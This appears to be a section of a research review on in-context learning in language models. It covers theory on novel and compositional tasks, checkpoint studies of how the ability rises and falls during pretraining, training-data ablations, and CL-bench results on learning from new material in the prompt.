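A familiar task can also come with unfamiliar inputs. Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning*, studied a single attention layer that must find the earlier example with the same input as the query. If all the test inputs are at right angles to the training inputs, the layer does no better than guessing. It can fail even when the test inputs lie in the span of the training inputs. When the query points in the direction of their average, the layer gives the matching example no more attention than any other.

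### New tasks made of trained steps

Some new tasks combine familiar steps in a new way. Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues studied this with parity tasks in *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (2025). Each task has a few secret positions in a string of zeros and ones, and the answer is 1 if the string has an odd number of ones at those positions. With ten positions, two of them secret, there are 45 tasks. Transformers trained on some of the 45 did only slightly better than guessing on the others, no matter how many tasks they had trained on.

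The model did succeed on unseen tasks when both the training and the test examples included intermediate steps, a form of chain of thought. Each example gave the parity so far after each secret position. For the string 1011 and secret positions 1, 3 and 4, the steps are 1, 0 and 1. The model could then identify the positions one at a time. With 15 positions, seven of them secret, training on 122 tasks was enough for more than 95% accuracy on about 6,400 unseen ones.

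The reason is that the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of parts. If a task has $T$ steps with $D$ choices at each, there can be $D^T$ tasks, but a learner only has to master $D$ choices per step. Abedsoltan and colleagues proved that a suitable learner needs about $D\ln(100DT)$ randomly chosen training tasks, which is 139 when there are 15 positions to choose from at each of seven steps. The proof concerns an idealized learner, but the transformers needed a similar number. The same approach worked for chains of translations, such as "butterfly" to "papillon" to "Schmetterling", where a model trained on a few hundred chains could handle about a million.

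Which tasks the researchers left out mattered more than how many. In tests with ten positions, three secret, they removed every training task that used positions 4 and 6 together. Accuracy on those tasks was still 96.2%, because the model had seen each position in other combinations. They then removed every task with position 5 as the second secret position. Accuracy on those tasks was 45.6%, no better than guessing, even though position 5 had appeared first or third in other tasks. The model had apparently learned each choice separately for each step.

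These successes also depended on examples that revealed the intermediate results. Without such examples, a model may carry out only part of a new combination. Wang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B examples in which each answer was an antonym, a capital city or a translation, spelled backwards. The model more often reversed the query word itself, without first finding its antonym, capital or translation.

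Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, apply the Bayesian account to such combinations. An ideal Bayesian predictor can never settle on a complete task that had zero probability in pretraining. But suppose a plan breaks the task into $K$ steps that did occur in pretraining, and the model performs them one at a time. With $N$ examples of every step, the total error is at most

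$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\beta_k e^{-\alpha_k N}+\varepsilon_k\right)$$

where $\alpha_k$ measures how clearly each example identifies step $k$, $\beta_k$ covers difficulties that don't depend on the number of examples, and $\varepsilon_k$ is the gap between the real model and the ideal predictor. More examples don't remove $\varepsilon_k$. If each of ten steps has an error of 2%, the bound for the whole task is 20%, and a single unreliable step can ruin the plan.

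They illustrated this with Llama3.2-3B, which they trained further on six-digit addition and then tested on seven-digit addition. One plan used only operations that the model had practiced. To add 1,234,567 and 7,654,321, for example, it could add 123,456 and 765,432, multiply the result by 10, and then add the sum of the last digits. Another plan required seven-digit additions along the way and did worse than asking for the answer directly. The researchers supplied both plans, so the experiment did not test whether a model can find a suitable plan for an unfamiliar task.

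### Familiar tasks with unfamiliar instructions

A prompt can also describe a familiar task in an unfamiliar way. In Indian English, "revert" can mean "reply", while in text about code it usually means "undo". Tong and colleagues call an instruction *unsupported* for a task if pretraining never paired it with that task, even if it was common elsewhere. They distinguish seven prompt formats. In six of them, a supported or unsupported instruction appears once, repeats unchanged with every example, or changes from example to example. In the seventh, only some of the examples contain an unsupported instruction, such as a typo.

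Their main result can be simplified to a competition between examples and instructions. Let $\alpha$ be the average evidence that an example provides for the intended task over a competing one. The log-odds in favor of the intended task after $N$ examples are then roughly

$$\alpha N-C\ \text{ for one misleading instruction},\qquad (\alpha-c)N\ \text{ if it changes with every example}$$

Here $C$ is the total evidence for the competing task from an instruction that stays the same, and $c$ is the evidence that each new instruction adds. Repeating the same instruction doesn't increase $C$, because the copies contain no new information. With $\alpha=0.5$ and $C=5$, 10 examples make the two tasks equally likely, and 20 make the intended one about 150 times as likely as the other. If the instructions vary and $c=0.6$, each additional example makes the intended task less likely.

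This conclusion depends on a strong assumption. An unsupported instruction has zero probability under the intended task, so Bayes' rule would exclude that task permanently. Tong and colleagues avoid this by starting from a familiar instruction and smoothly extending its score to the unsupported one. The training data don't determine the extended value, so the guarantee applies to real models only to the extent that they behave like this extension.

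An experiment with the language model Qwen3-235B-A22B fits the prediction. Every example was a correct sum of two three-digit numbers, but the researchers sometimes replaced the plus sign. When every example used the same multiplication sign, the probability of the correct digits changed a lot at first and settled down as the researchers added examples. When they chose randomly among multiplication, division and minus signs, the probability kept jumping even in prompts with close to 50 examples. These signs surely occurred near sums somewhere in the pretraining text, so the experiment tests misleading notation more than notation absent from training.

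The content of the examples also affects $\alpha$. The pairs Japan–Tokyo and France–Paris fit both "capital" and "largest city", while Australia–Sydney and Turkey–Istanbul fit only the second. Tong and colleagues ran a test that asked for a sport associated with each country. The same Qwen3 model reached 20% accuracy with eight ambiguous examples and 60% with eight that clearly identified the rule. A model may therefore sometimes appear unable to learn a new task because the examples fit several tasks.

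### Four grades of novelty

Much of the disagreement about whether models can learn new tasks comes from calling different things new. It helps to separate four cases:

| What is new | Evidence of success | Evidence of failure |
|---|---|---|
| A member of a trained family | Unseen linear functions (Garg and colleagues) | Unseen parity tasks without intermediate steps (Abedsoltan and colleagues) |
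| A region of the family that training did not cover | Linear tasks outside a wide cap (Goddard and colleagues) | Linear tasks outside a narrow cap (Goddard and colleagues); extremely rare wave frequencies (Yadlowsky and colleagues) |
| A composition of trained parts | Mixtures of fixed cosine waves (Kwon and colleagues); parity tasks with intermediate steps (Abedsoltan and colleagues) | A line plus a wave (Yadlowsky and colleagues); answers with reversed letters (Wang and colleagues) |
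| A family | Clothing images after training on digits (Kirsch and colleagues) | Sums of squares after training on linear functions; random word classes in Llama (Wang and colleagues) |

The strongest evidence is that models can learn new members of a family, provided that training included enough tasks. For compositions and for regions that training didn't cover, the results depend on which tasks training included and on what can be inferred from the examples. The evidence on new families is mostly negative. The main exception in the table involves digits and clothing, but it is an exception only if the two belong to different families, and the task had the same form for both.

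*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) uses a similar scale for operations on strings of letters. The tests range from the same operations as in training, to new combinations of trained operations, to combinations that are only partly familiar, to operations that never occurred in training. The scale works well when researchers choose the operations and can list everything the model was trained on.

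In other cases, the classification of a new task depends on how the researcher defines the family. Goddard and colleagues count a linear task outside the cap as outside the training distribution. Wang and colleagues reserve that description for larger changes, and by their standard the same task is another linear function. A line plus a wave is a composition of two trained families. But a researcher who defined the family as "all weighted sums of a line and a wave" could call it an uncovered region, since training included only the sums in which one of the weights was zero.

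A task's family is therefore a poor guide to whether a model will learn it. Waves with frequencies of 1 and 6 belong to the same family, yet a model can succeed on one and fail on the other. It matters more whether the method the network learned in training also gives the right answer on the new task. Least squares works for any set of coefficients, so a network that has learned something close to it can handle linear tasks it never saw. The same method fails on sums of squares, however many examples the prompt contains.

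## Does pretraining shape in-context learning in language models the same way?

The small networks were cheap to train, so researchers could retrain them on different data as often as they liked. Large language models cost far too much to retrain this way, and *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) notes that even studies of induction heads have mostly relied on synthetic tasks. But a few developers publish their training data along with checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during pretraining. By testing successive checkpoints, researchers can see how a model's use of context changed during training.

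### In-context learning that comes and goes

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested checkpoints of OLMo3, with 7 and 32 billion weights, and Apertus, with 8 and 70 billion. These models trained on 9 to 90 times the amount of text given by the Chinchilla rule, a common guide to how much text suits a model of a given size. The training text was in random order, and the researchers left out later training stages that use other kinds of data.

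Wen and colleagues' flipped-label test is like the flip test that Singh and colleagues gave their small networks, but with texts instead of images. The prompt might label "a great movie" negative and "terrible film" positive, then ask about another review. A model that follows the examples gives the reversed label. Wen and colleagues used eight collections of texts sorted by sentiment or topic, put 24 to 100 examples in each prompt, and compared the probabilities of the two labels.

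The models switched repeatedly between the two behaviors during training. On IMDB film reviews, the small models kept giving the usual labels, while the large ones often followed the examples. When the examples had correct labels, accuracy was steady across checkpoints, so ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed the switching.

The test comes from an older debate about whether examples teach a model a task or only indicate which familiar task to perform. As Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) recount in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Min and colleagues found in 2022 that language models often classified text correctly even when the examples had random labels, and Wei and colleagues found in 2023 that small models depended on the usual meanings of labels while large ones could also use unrelated labels. That same year, Pan and colleagues named the two abilities task learning and task recognition,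 and Kossen and colleagues reported that labels in a prompt affect predictions but can't fully override preferences from pretraining. These studies all tested finished models, but the results from OLMo3 and Apertus suggest the answer can also depend on when training stopped.

Another of Wen and colleagues' tests gives the clearest figures. The prompt contains simple arithmetic problems whose answers are 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by one that breaks the pattern. For example, after "8 − 7", "1 + 1" and "192 − 189", the model must solve "68 − 60". The correct answer is 8, but continuing the pattern gives 4. The larger OLMo3 model scored 81% after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

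In this collapse, the model switched from one pattern in the prompt (each answer solves its sum) to another (each answer is one more than the last). The 4 therefore still came from the context, not from memorized answers. Only the flipped-label test puts the context in conflict with stored associations, so it is the better comparison with the small networks.

### Why a later checkpoint can be worse

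Wen and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations for the switching. The switching also appeared when they measured probabilities instead of counting correct answers, so small changes tipping answers from right to wrong did not cause it. One more training step barely changed the model's answers, even with a high learning rate. Averaging the weights of five neighboring checkpoints reduced the swings but didn't remove them.

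They suggest that the cause is limited capacity. On this account, circuits that carry out general methods compete for space with simpler ones that formed early in training, and the text in each stretch of training determines which prevail. Larger models generalized more often, which fits this explanation. The researchers also continued training the larger OLMo3 model on text chosen for its apparent effect on the sums test. The model kept giving correct answers when trained on one selection, kept following the pattern when trained on another, and continued to switch between the two when trained on randomly chosen text. This is good evidence that the recent training text matters, but it doesn't show that the model was short of capacity.

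The switching doesn't affect all tasks at once, either. Across checkpoints, the correlation between flipped-label scores on two collections of film reviews was only 0.43, and between sentiment and topic tasks it was close to zero. Scores on paraphrased versions of the same collection rose and fell together. So the same checkpoint may be "generalizing" on one task and "memorizing" on another. For example, it may follow flipped labels for short reviews but ignore them for long ones, which contain more words with an obvious sentiment.

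The differences can still matter after further training. Wen and colleagues compared two checkpoints of the larger OLMo3 model, one from 4.5 trillion tokens that did well across their tests and one from 4.9 trillion that did badly. After the same additional training on mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the later one scored 29.8%. After general training that included some safety examples, the earlier checkpoint resisted 53% of attacks that supply the beginning of a harmful answer, and the later one resisted 21%. The earlier checkpoint also did better than the final pretraining checkpoint. Because they chose the two checkpoints for their extreme scores, the gap between typical neighboring checkpoints is probably smaller.

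### Compared with transience in small models

The small networks usually switched permanently from following the context to using stored labels, although in-context learning returned in a few runs. The language models went back and forth, but their long-term trend was to generalize more often, the opposite of transience.

The training data offer a plausible reason. In the bursty image sequences, a character's stored label was always correct, so once a network had memorized it, training no longer pushed the network to use the context. Text never becomes that predictable, because new names keep appearing and familiar words keep turning up in unusual senses. According to the formula of Musat and colleagues, such cases keep the training signal for in-context learning from vanishing.

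*Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) reports that memorization can overwrite in-context learning in real language models when researchers make them store more information in their weights. In the paper's theory, a model learns one predictor that uses the context and another that uses information stored in its weights. It comes to rely on the second where extra training has made that predictor more confident. Ordinary pretraining, however, may never produce the conditions for this loss of in-context learning.

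Niu and colleagues had earlier tracked how well Pythia, a family of models with public checkpoints, continued patterns of random tokens over the course of training. The models could continue these patterns, which they can't have memorized, but they did worse when the patterns contained rarer tokens. Induction heads in real models are therefore less general than the rule "copy whatever came next last time". The performance gap between common and rare tokens tended to level off during training. Anand and colleagues had found that one Pythia model failed more completely, but they used random embeddings in place of real tokens.

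Niu and colleagues also found that performance on complex tasks improved gradually, while simple pattern tasks seemed to improve suddenly. They warn that the checkpoints may be too far apart to show what happened in between.

### From copying an example to applying a rule

In most prompts, a model can get the right answer either by copying a similar example or by working out the rule, so we can't tell from its accuracy which it did. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, designed a task in which the two methods give different answers. Each prompt defines endings for made-up words, such as "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. The model sees three of the four possible combinations and has to produce the fourth on a new word. For example, if the prompt includes "big one zud = zud-or-um", the right answer for "big many wug" is "wug-or-nak", but copying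 the ending from the closest example gives "wug-or-um".

The researchers compared the probabilities of these two answers:

$$m=\log p(\text{correct})-\log p(\text{copied})$$

A positive $m$ means that the model prefers the correct form. They then measured which part of the prompt this preference depends on by blocking attention from the answer position to selected tokens. If $\Delta_{\text{example}}$ is the change in $m$ after blocking the misleading "-um" in the closest example, and $\Delta_{\text{request}}$ the change after blocking the word "many" in the question, the balance is the average of

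$$D=|\Delta_{\text{example}}|-|\Delta_{\text{request}}|$$

$D$ is positive when the example has more influence and negative when the question does. In Pythia-2.8B, which usually copied, blocking the misleading ending reversed the model's preference, raising $m$ from −2.1 to 2.6. In Qwen3-8B, which usually answered correctly, blocking "many" also reversed the preference, lowering $m$ from 8.9 to −1.5.

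Of 17 finished models, six gave the copied answer clearly more probability than the correct one, eight did the reverse, and three showed no clear difference. Model size was a poor predictor of which answer got more probability. Pythia-12B gave the copied answer 80% of the two answers' combined probability, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B gave it 9%.

The checkpoints show when each part of the skill appeared. The figures are training tokens, and several are estimates from fitted curves:

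| Milestone | OLMo-2-7B | OLMo-2-13B | Pythia-1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the definition of the first ending | 76 billion | 34 billion | About 54 billion |
| Writes combinations that the prompt has shown | 224 billion | 174 billion | Within 300 billion |
| Applies the definition of the second ending | 338 billion | 245 billion | Not reached |
| The question outweighs the closest example | 336–630 billion | 168–336 billion, with a later reversal | Not reached |
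| Picks the missing combination from four choices more often than chance | 1.5 trillion | 1.8 trillion | Not reached |
| Writes the missing combination in at least 15% of cases | 3.6 trillion | Not within 5 trillion | Not reached |

OLMo-2-7B could apply each definition on its own more than a trillion training tokens before it could reliably choose their combination. For much of that time, its answers already depended more on the question than on the misleading example, but its accuracy was still at or below chance, so accuracy alone would not have shown this progress.

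Pythia may have failed partly because its training was short. Its runs ended at 300 billion tokens, and OLMo-2-7B had not yet made the switch at that point in its own training. But longer training does not guarantee success, since Amber-7B still failed after 1.3 trillion tokens and OLMoE after 5 trillion. Seven of the 17 series of checkpoints ended above chance. In each of the seven, the question had outweighed the example at least once by the time accuracy rose, though one older OLMo series wavered for a long time, and in another model both changes had already happened by the first public checkpoint.

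The order doesn't hold for all in-context learning. In a version of the task with short codes instead of word endings, OLMo-2-7B could write missing combinations after 131 billion tokens, but didn't reliably write the ones it had been shown until 815 billion. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B directly on the made-up words, accuracy and the switch appeared almost together, within the first 20 steps.

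In OLMo-2-7B, the question's influence varied in size between neighboring checkpoints, but after the switch it always stayed larger than the example's. So the reversals that Wen and colleagues found in newer OLMo models don't appear in every measure of how a model uses its context.

### Changing the training text

Checkpoints can show when an ability appeared, but researchers have to change the training text to find out which text produced it. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, started from the fact that ordinary documents rarely look like lists of worked examples but often contain phrases built on the same template. In one medical text, "mortality rates again in 2015" comes before "infant mortality in 2013", and the first phrase helps to predict that the second will end with a year.

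To find such pairs, the researchers trained a small GPT-2 model for one step on an earlier phrase and checked whether it got better at predicting the last token of a later one. If $w$ are the original weights, $w'$ the updated ones, and $x$ the token that follows the words $c$, the strength of the pair is

$$\alpha=\log p(x\mid c;\,w')-\log p(x\mid c;\,w)$$

For the strongest pairs, they replaced the last token of the later phrase with a random one. They then continued training four GPT-2 models, with 117 million to 1.6 billion weights, on the altered text. In-context accuracy, measured as the margin over guessing on nine tasks, fell by these amounts compared with models that continued on clean text:

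| Tokens replaced | Average fall in in-context accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random tokens | 1.5% |
| Tokens that depend on distant text but don't belong to a parallel structure | 17.5% |
| Parallel structures that don't end in the same two tokens | 37.9% |
| All parallel structures | 51.1% |

After fine-tuning on the same tasks, the models trained without parallel structures did as well as those trained with random replacements. So they could still do the tasks but were worse at learning them from a prompt. The effect was smaller in larger models: in-context learning performance fell by about 70% in the smallest and 38% in the largest.

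The main weakness is that all four models could already learn in context before the experiment began. Random endings also teach a model that parallel phrases are unreliable, in addition to depriving it of practice. The experiment shows that training text can damage the ability, which is weaker evidence about where the ability came from.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, avoided both problems. They trained models with a billion weights from scratch on unchanged text, but removed the reward for copying by excluding from the loss any token that completed a pair of tokens already in the context. If "Mrs Dursley" appeared twice, for example, the prediction of the second "Dursley" didn't count. This excluded 31.7% of the 41.7 billion training tokens.

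The model trained without copying became much worse at completing repeated random sequences. After 5,000 steps, it did so 13% of the time, compared with 94% for both an ordinary model and one for which the researchers had excluded the same number of randomly chosen tokens. But on 34 tasks where the answer is not a copy, such as naming capitals and translating words, its average accuracy at the end of training was 19.5%, close to the ordinary model's 20.6%. The ordinary model got part of its score by repeating answers from the prompt. When no example in the prompt had the same answer as the query, it scored 15.1%, while the model trained without copying scored 22.1%.

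A stricter version, which also excluded near-copies, lowered ordinary scores further, but models could still do many of these tasks. Neither version removed induction heads entirely, so weak ones could still have helped.

These results point to a narrower role for induction heads. They are more convincing than results from switching the heads off in a finished model, because a network trained without much copying could develop differently. They also agree with the table above, in which parallel phrases mattered even when they were not repetitions.

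Researchers can also estimate which training documents produced an ability. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, calculated how strongly each sample in a stretch of training pushed particular attention heads toward induction in four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million weights. The most influential samples were full of repetition, including LaTeX, XML, computer code and strings of nonsense such as "AczgAczgAczg". Leaving out these samples, at most a tenth of the total, made induction heads form later, and repeating them made the heads form earlier. Adding or removing random samples had no such effect.

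The heads eventually became about equally strong in every version, and they still grew somewhat when the researchers excluded 95% of the samples. The heads therefore don't depend on any small set of documents, and influential samples only change how soon the heads form.

In-context learning changed along with the heads, which Chen, Luo and Pan take as evidence of a causal link. However, they measured in-context learning as Olsson and colleagues had, by the drop in loss along a text. Şahin and colleagues found that a similar measure mainly reflects copying. By that measure, their model appeared to get worse during training, but it still performed well on tasks that need more than copying. The link is therefore well supported for copying but not for in-context learning in general.

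Aoyama and colleagues kept the context length fixed and varied repetition in natural text by choosing passages with more or fewer repeated word pairs. More repetition made induction heads grow faster and stronger but didn't clearly change when they began to form. When only 30% of the passages contained repeated pairs, no induction heads formed. This result is the closest equivalent in natural text to Chan and colleagues' finding that networks don't learn in context without burstiness.

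Burstiness is harder to isolate in text. *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training* (2024) measures it by how unevenly tokens occur within a training sequence, and notes that duplicated text also raises burstiness and may harm a model. A corpus can therefore be bursty because its documents stay on one subject, or merely because it repeats passages.

Yang and colleagues added text instead of removing it. They continued training SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion weights, and replaced 3% of its text with artificial documents that defined endings for made-up words and then asked for combinations. Within 50 million tokens, the model had almost stopped preferring the copied answer and wrote the correct form in 56% of cases. Ordinary passages that defined a term and later used it had no such effect, even after a billion tokens. In a smaller model, penalizing the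 attention heads that favored copying also had no such effect.

The new skill was narrow. When the researchers gave similar training to five models with 7 to 8 billion weights, all of them mastered the word-ending task but showed no general improvement on other tests of combining rules. After a different kind of training, in which the answer depended on a definition in the prompt, SmolLM2 became better at classifying text with made-up labels, by 17.6 percentage points on one dataset, 17.2 on another and 3.7 on a third, but no better at the word endings. In each case, training improved the particular use of context that it had rewarded.

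### Why nobody can count the tasks in a text corpus

Raventós and colleagues knew how many training tasks they had used, but there are many reasonable ways to divide a text corpus into tasks. One of the parallel structures that Chen, Zhao and colleagues found was a basketball player's name followed by the player's position. The number of tasks depends on whether this counts as a task in itself, part of a larger task of naming any athlete's position, or part of the still larger task of stating facts about people.

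Tasks in text can also be nested, whereas each prompt in the regression experiments contained exactly one task. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small", "it" refers to the suitcase, but if the last word is "big", it refers to the trophy. Lampinen and colleagues count even working out what "it" refers to as in-context learning. The same sentence could appear in a story whose characters and style also help to predict the next word.

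Chen, Zhao and colleagues propose that each type of parallel structure corresponds to a pretraining task. Their method finds pairs of phrases but doesn't sort them into types. The pairs it finds depend on the model used to detect them and on how strong a pair must be to count. Researchers can use the method to compare altered versions of a corpus, but not to estimate, even roughly, how many tasks the corpus contains.

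Even a complete list of tasks would not settle how to count them, because some patterns in text are vastly more common than others, whereas the regression tasks were equally common. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 tasks, and one of them supplies half of all the examples while the rest share the other half equally. The plain count is 1,000. Statisticians also use an "effective number", which is the number of equally common tasks that would have the same diversity. One standard formula, based on entropy, gives 63, and another, based on the chance that two random examples share a task, gives 4. No experiment has established which of these figures would matter for a threshold.

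Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) show mathematically in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* that a model's in-context performance on any task depends on the whole collection of tasks in its pretraining. They tested their theory on synthetic data, where that collection is known. For a language model, the theory implies that the mix of tasks matters, but it can't be used to find the unknown number of tasks in the pretraining data.

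The claim that a large language model is "above the threshold" is therefore not based on a measured number of training tasks. The threshold is also unknown, since it varied with network size and task complexity in small experiments. The number of training tasks can't be inferred from what a model can do, either. A model may succeed on a new task because its training covered many tasks or because it included a very similar one. Llama may have failed to learn arbitrary word classes in Wang and colleagues' tests because it trained on too few tasks or on none of the right kind.

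Researchers could get around the counting problem by adding a known number of artificial tasks to ordinary text. They could train several language models on the same corpus, adding ten tasks from one family for the first model, a thousand for the second and so on, then test each model on new tasks from that family. This would measure a threshold for that family only. The training that Yang and colleagues added mainly improved the kind of context use it targeted, so a language model may have a separate threshold for each family and could be above some and below others.

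## How well do current models learn from material they were not trained on?

Nobody can list the tasks in a large language model's training text, but researchers can write material that the text didn't contain. A model can reliably answer questions that depend on this material only by learning from the prompt. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang et al., 2026), from Tencent and Fudan University, is a large test built on this principle.

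### New knowledge in the prompt

CL-bench has 500 contexts and 1,899 tasks that depend on them. To make the knowledge new, experts invented it, altered real facts and definitions, or chose very recent or obscure specialist material. They spent about 20 hours on each context and its tasks. Inputs average about 10,000 tokens, and the longest is 65,000. About half of the tasks build on earlier ones in the same conversation. When the researchers removed the contexts, the model they tested solved less than 1% of the tasks.

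Dou and colleagues call this ability "context learning" and reserve "in-context learning" for picking up simple patterns from instructions and examples. Lampinen and colleagues use "in-context learning" in a broader sense that includes this ability.

| Category | What the context contains | Tasks | Solved by GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge reasoning | Specialist knowledge, such as the law of an invented country | 663 | 25.3% |
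| Rule system application | The rules of a new game, programming language or technical standard | 566 | 23.7% |
| Procedural task execution | Product manuals and workflows | 471 | 23.8% |
| Empirical discovery and simulation | Data or a simulated environment whose laws the model must work out | 199 | 18.1% |

In one task, the context is the documentation for a drone delivery system called SkyNet Logistics, and the model must turn an operator's instructions into code. The operator wants drone D-998 to carry hazardous material to Sector 4 in gusting wind, and demands a function that bypasses the safety checks. The documentation contains no such function. Under its instructions, the model must refuse unsafe requests and offer an alternative that uses only documented functions. Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused, but its alternative left out the required request for airspace clearance and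 did not fill in the drone's number or the destination. It met two of the four requirements, so it failed the task.

Each task has a list of yes-or-no requirements, 16.6 on average, and a model solves the task only if its answer meets all of them. GPT-5.1 judges the answers, and human annotators who checked 100 of them found its verdicts more than 90% accurate. In the original paper, GPT-5.1 also scored highest of the ten models tested, solving 23.7% of tasks, while the average was 17.2%. Its successor, GPT-5.2, solved only 18.1%.

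### Scores since February 2026

Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report the most recent scores in *Learning to Learn from Context*. They tested several newer models in September. They also used CL-bench Life, a companion test with 405 tasks about everyday material such as group chats, fitness logs and the revision history of shared documents.

| Model | CL-bench | CL-bench Life |
|---|---|---|
| Hy4-preview (Tencent) | 27.6% | 21.5% |
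| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 27.0% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T (Alibaba) | 23.9% | 17.3% |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 20.9% | 12.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B (Google) | 15.4% | 10.4% |

The best score therefore rose by about four percentage points in seven months. The comparison leaves out the strongest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so it doesn't show the highest score that current models can reach. Tencent helped create the benchmark, and its own model has the top score, though Kimi K3, from another company, scored nearly as high.

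*Ask Before You Answer* (Qi, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) tested four models on CL-bench Life. When the models answered directly, Kimi K3 solved 19.0% of the tasks, Grok 4.7 17.5%, GPT-6-Luna 12.1% and GLM-5 9.9%.

### Why models fail

Some failures may come from long inputs. In Dou and colleagues' results by input length, every model reported solved fewer tasks as inputs grew longer. Length mattered less on CL-bench Life, where Qi and colleagues found that the share of individual requirements met was only one to four points lower for the longest quarter of contexts than for the shortest quarter. Neither result isolates the effect of length, because longer contexts may also come with harder tasks.

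Strict scoring explains more of the low scores, because a task counts as solved only if the model meets every requirement. A model that meets each requirement with an independent probability of 95% would solve only 42% of tasks with 17 requirements. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.1 with medium reasoning effort met 76% of the individual requirements in CL-bench but solved only 22.6% of the tasks. It failed 281 tasks by exactly one requirement. Allowing one miss per task would raise its score to about 37%.

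Zhong and colleagues first tried 12 existing methods for searching the context, reorganizing it or having the model check its own work. None beat ordinary prompting by more than one point. They then sorted the requirements into two main kinds. *Content* requirements cover the facts an answer must state, and *specifications* cover the context's rules about form, procedure or required actions. For example, a context about event logs may require the exact warning "Sequence_Gap_Warning" when an event number is skipped. A model that notices the missing number but writes a different warning meets the content requirement but not the specification.

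Specifications made up 55% of the requirements, content 23%, and the rest were ambiguous. The researchers could trace 95.5% of the specifications to the task or its context, mostly to explicit statements. Only 0.4% had no basis in either, and for the rest, the excerpts were too short to judge. So missing information doesn't explain most of these failures. But a model could infer only 23% of the specifications from the user's request alone and had to find the others in the surrounding material.

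Their remedy, called PSCI, makes the model find the requirements before it answers:

1. The model reads the context and lists what a valid answer must do.
2. It writes a draft with this list in view.
3. It checks the draft against each item on the list.
4. It repairs whatever the draft got wrong.

Without showing the model the official requirements, PSCI raised GPT-5.1 from 22.6% to 28.1%, Gemini 3 Pro from 16.1% to 22.3%, and the smaller Qwen3.5-27B from 14.1% to 19.4%. The content of the list matters, since performance fell below the ordinary level when the model received shuffled lists that didn't match the task. Extra computation can't explain the improvement, because a general self-critique with the same amount of computation brought no gain.

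Zhong and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that finding specifications is a key bottleneck. In tasks that failed by one requirement, the missed requirement was a specification 75% of the time, though specifications make up only 55% of all requirements. Overall, however, specifications were no harder than the rest. GPT-5.1's pass rate averaged 77% on the kinds of specification they list, weighted by number of items, and 76% on all requirements. With PSCI, both averages rose by about five points, so the method seems to help with requirements in general.

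A model can also find the specifications and still fail the task. The model's lists covered 94% of the official specifications. With about nine specifications per task, random omissions would leave roughly 60% of the lists complete. GPT-5.1 solved only 28% of the tasks, so many failures must come from errors in applying the specifications or from other requirements. This agrees with the error analysis by Dou and colleagues, in which every model misapplied something from the context in at least 60% of its failures. Stronger models tended to overlook less, but they misapplied information about as often as weaker ones.

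Qi and colleagues found a similar difficulty in everyday material. In one CL-bench Life task, a user pastes in fifty chess games and says they are uncomfortable with chess notation. Two turns later, the user asks which moves would have been better, and all four models answered in chess notation. Across the benchmark, the models met 81% of the requirements that shared most of their important words with the final request and 67% of the others.

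Their method also writes out requirements and questions before answering. It raised the four models' average score from 14.6% to 21.0%, compared with 18.2% for PSCI. When the parts of the method were added one at a time on GPT-6-Luna, a fixed set of general instructions raised the score from 12.1% to 17.0%. These included reading every relevant part, taking account of later corrections and including every item that qualifies. Adding questions written for the particular task raised the score to 18.8%, but a final round of checking and repair lowered it to 16.5%. Across all four models, that final round made no statistically significant difference to the share of tasks solved.

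General advice adds no information about the task, so if it removes some failures, those failures came from how the model normally reads and answers, not from an inability to learn the material. Even with the advice, GPT-6-Luna failed more than 80% of the tasks.

### Learning a language from one book

An earlier test used a real language instead of invented rules. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*, Tanzer and colleagues (2023) chose Kalamang, which has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet. They gave language models material from a grammar book, a word list and a small collection of translated sentences, and asked them to translate between Kalamang and English.

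The translations were scored with chrF, which measures how many short sequences of characters a translation shares with a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100. The best model scores were 44.7 into English and 45.8 into Kalamang. A person who learned from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0.

In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, Aycock and colleagues (2024) separated the Kalamang book's grammar explanations from its example sentences and found that almost all the improvement came from the examples. Results were similar for Nepali and Guarani. An ordinary translation model that they fine-tuned on the example sentences did about as well as a language model given the whole book.

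The two studies show that a good score can mislead us about what a model learned. The models did use new material, but mainly by matching words and phrases to translated examples, a skill they could easily have learned from multilingual text in pretraining. Models do seem able to follow some explanations. Many CL-bench tasks depend on rules stated in prose, and models solve some of them while solving almost none without the context. Examples may simply be more useful than descriptions for translation. Aycock and colleagues found that grammatical information did help with more linguistic tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical.

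### Rules the model must discover

In most of CL-bench, the context states the rules. But in the empirical discovery and simulation category, the model often has to infer them from data, and the ten models originally tested solved an average of only 11.8% of the tasks. The researchers still choose that data, whereas in an interactive test the model must also choose the actions that produce the evidence it learns from.

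*Continual Learning Bench*, a separate benchmark despite its similar name, contains sequences of tasks that share a hidden structure, such as an opponent's strategy, the spread of a disease or the layout of a codebase. Only a system that carries information from one task to the next can discover this structure.

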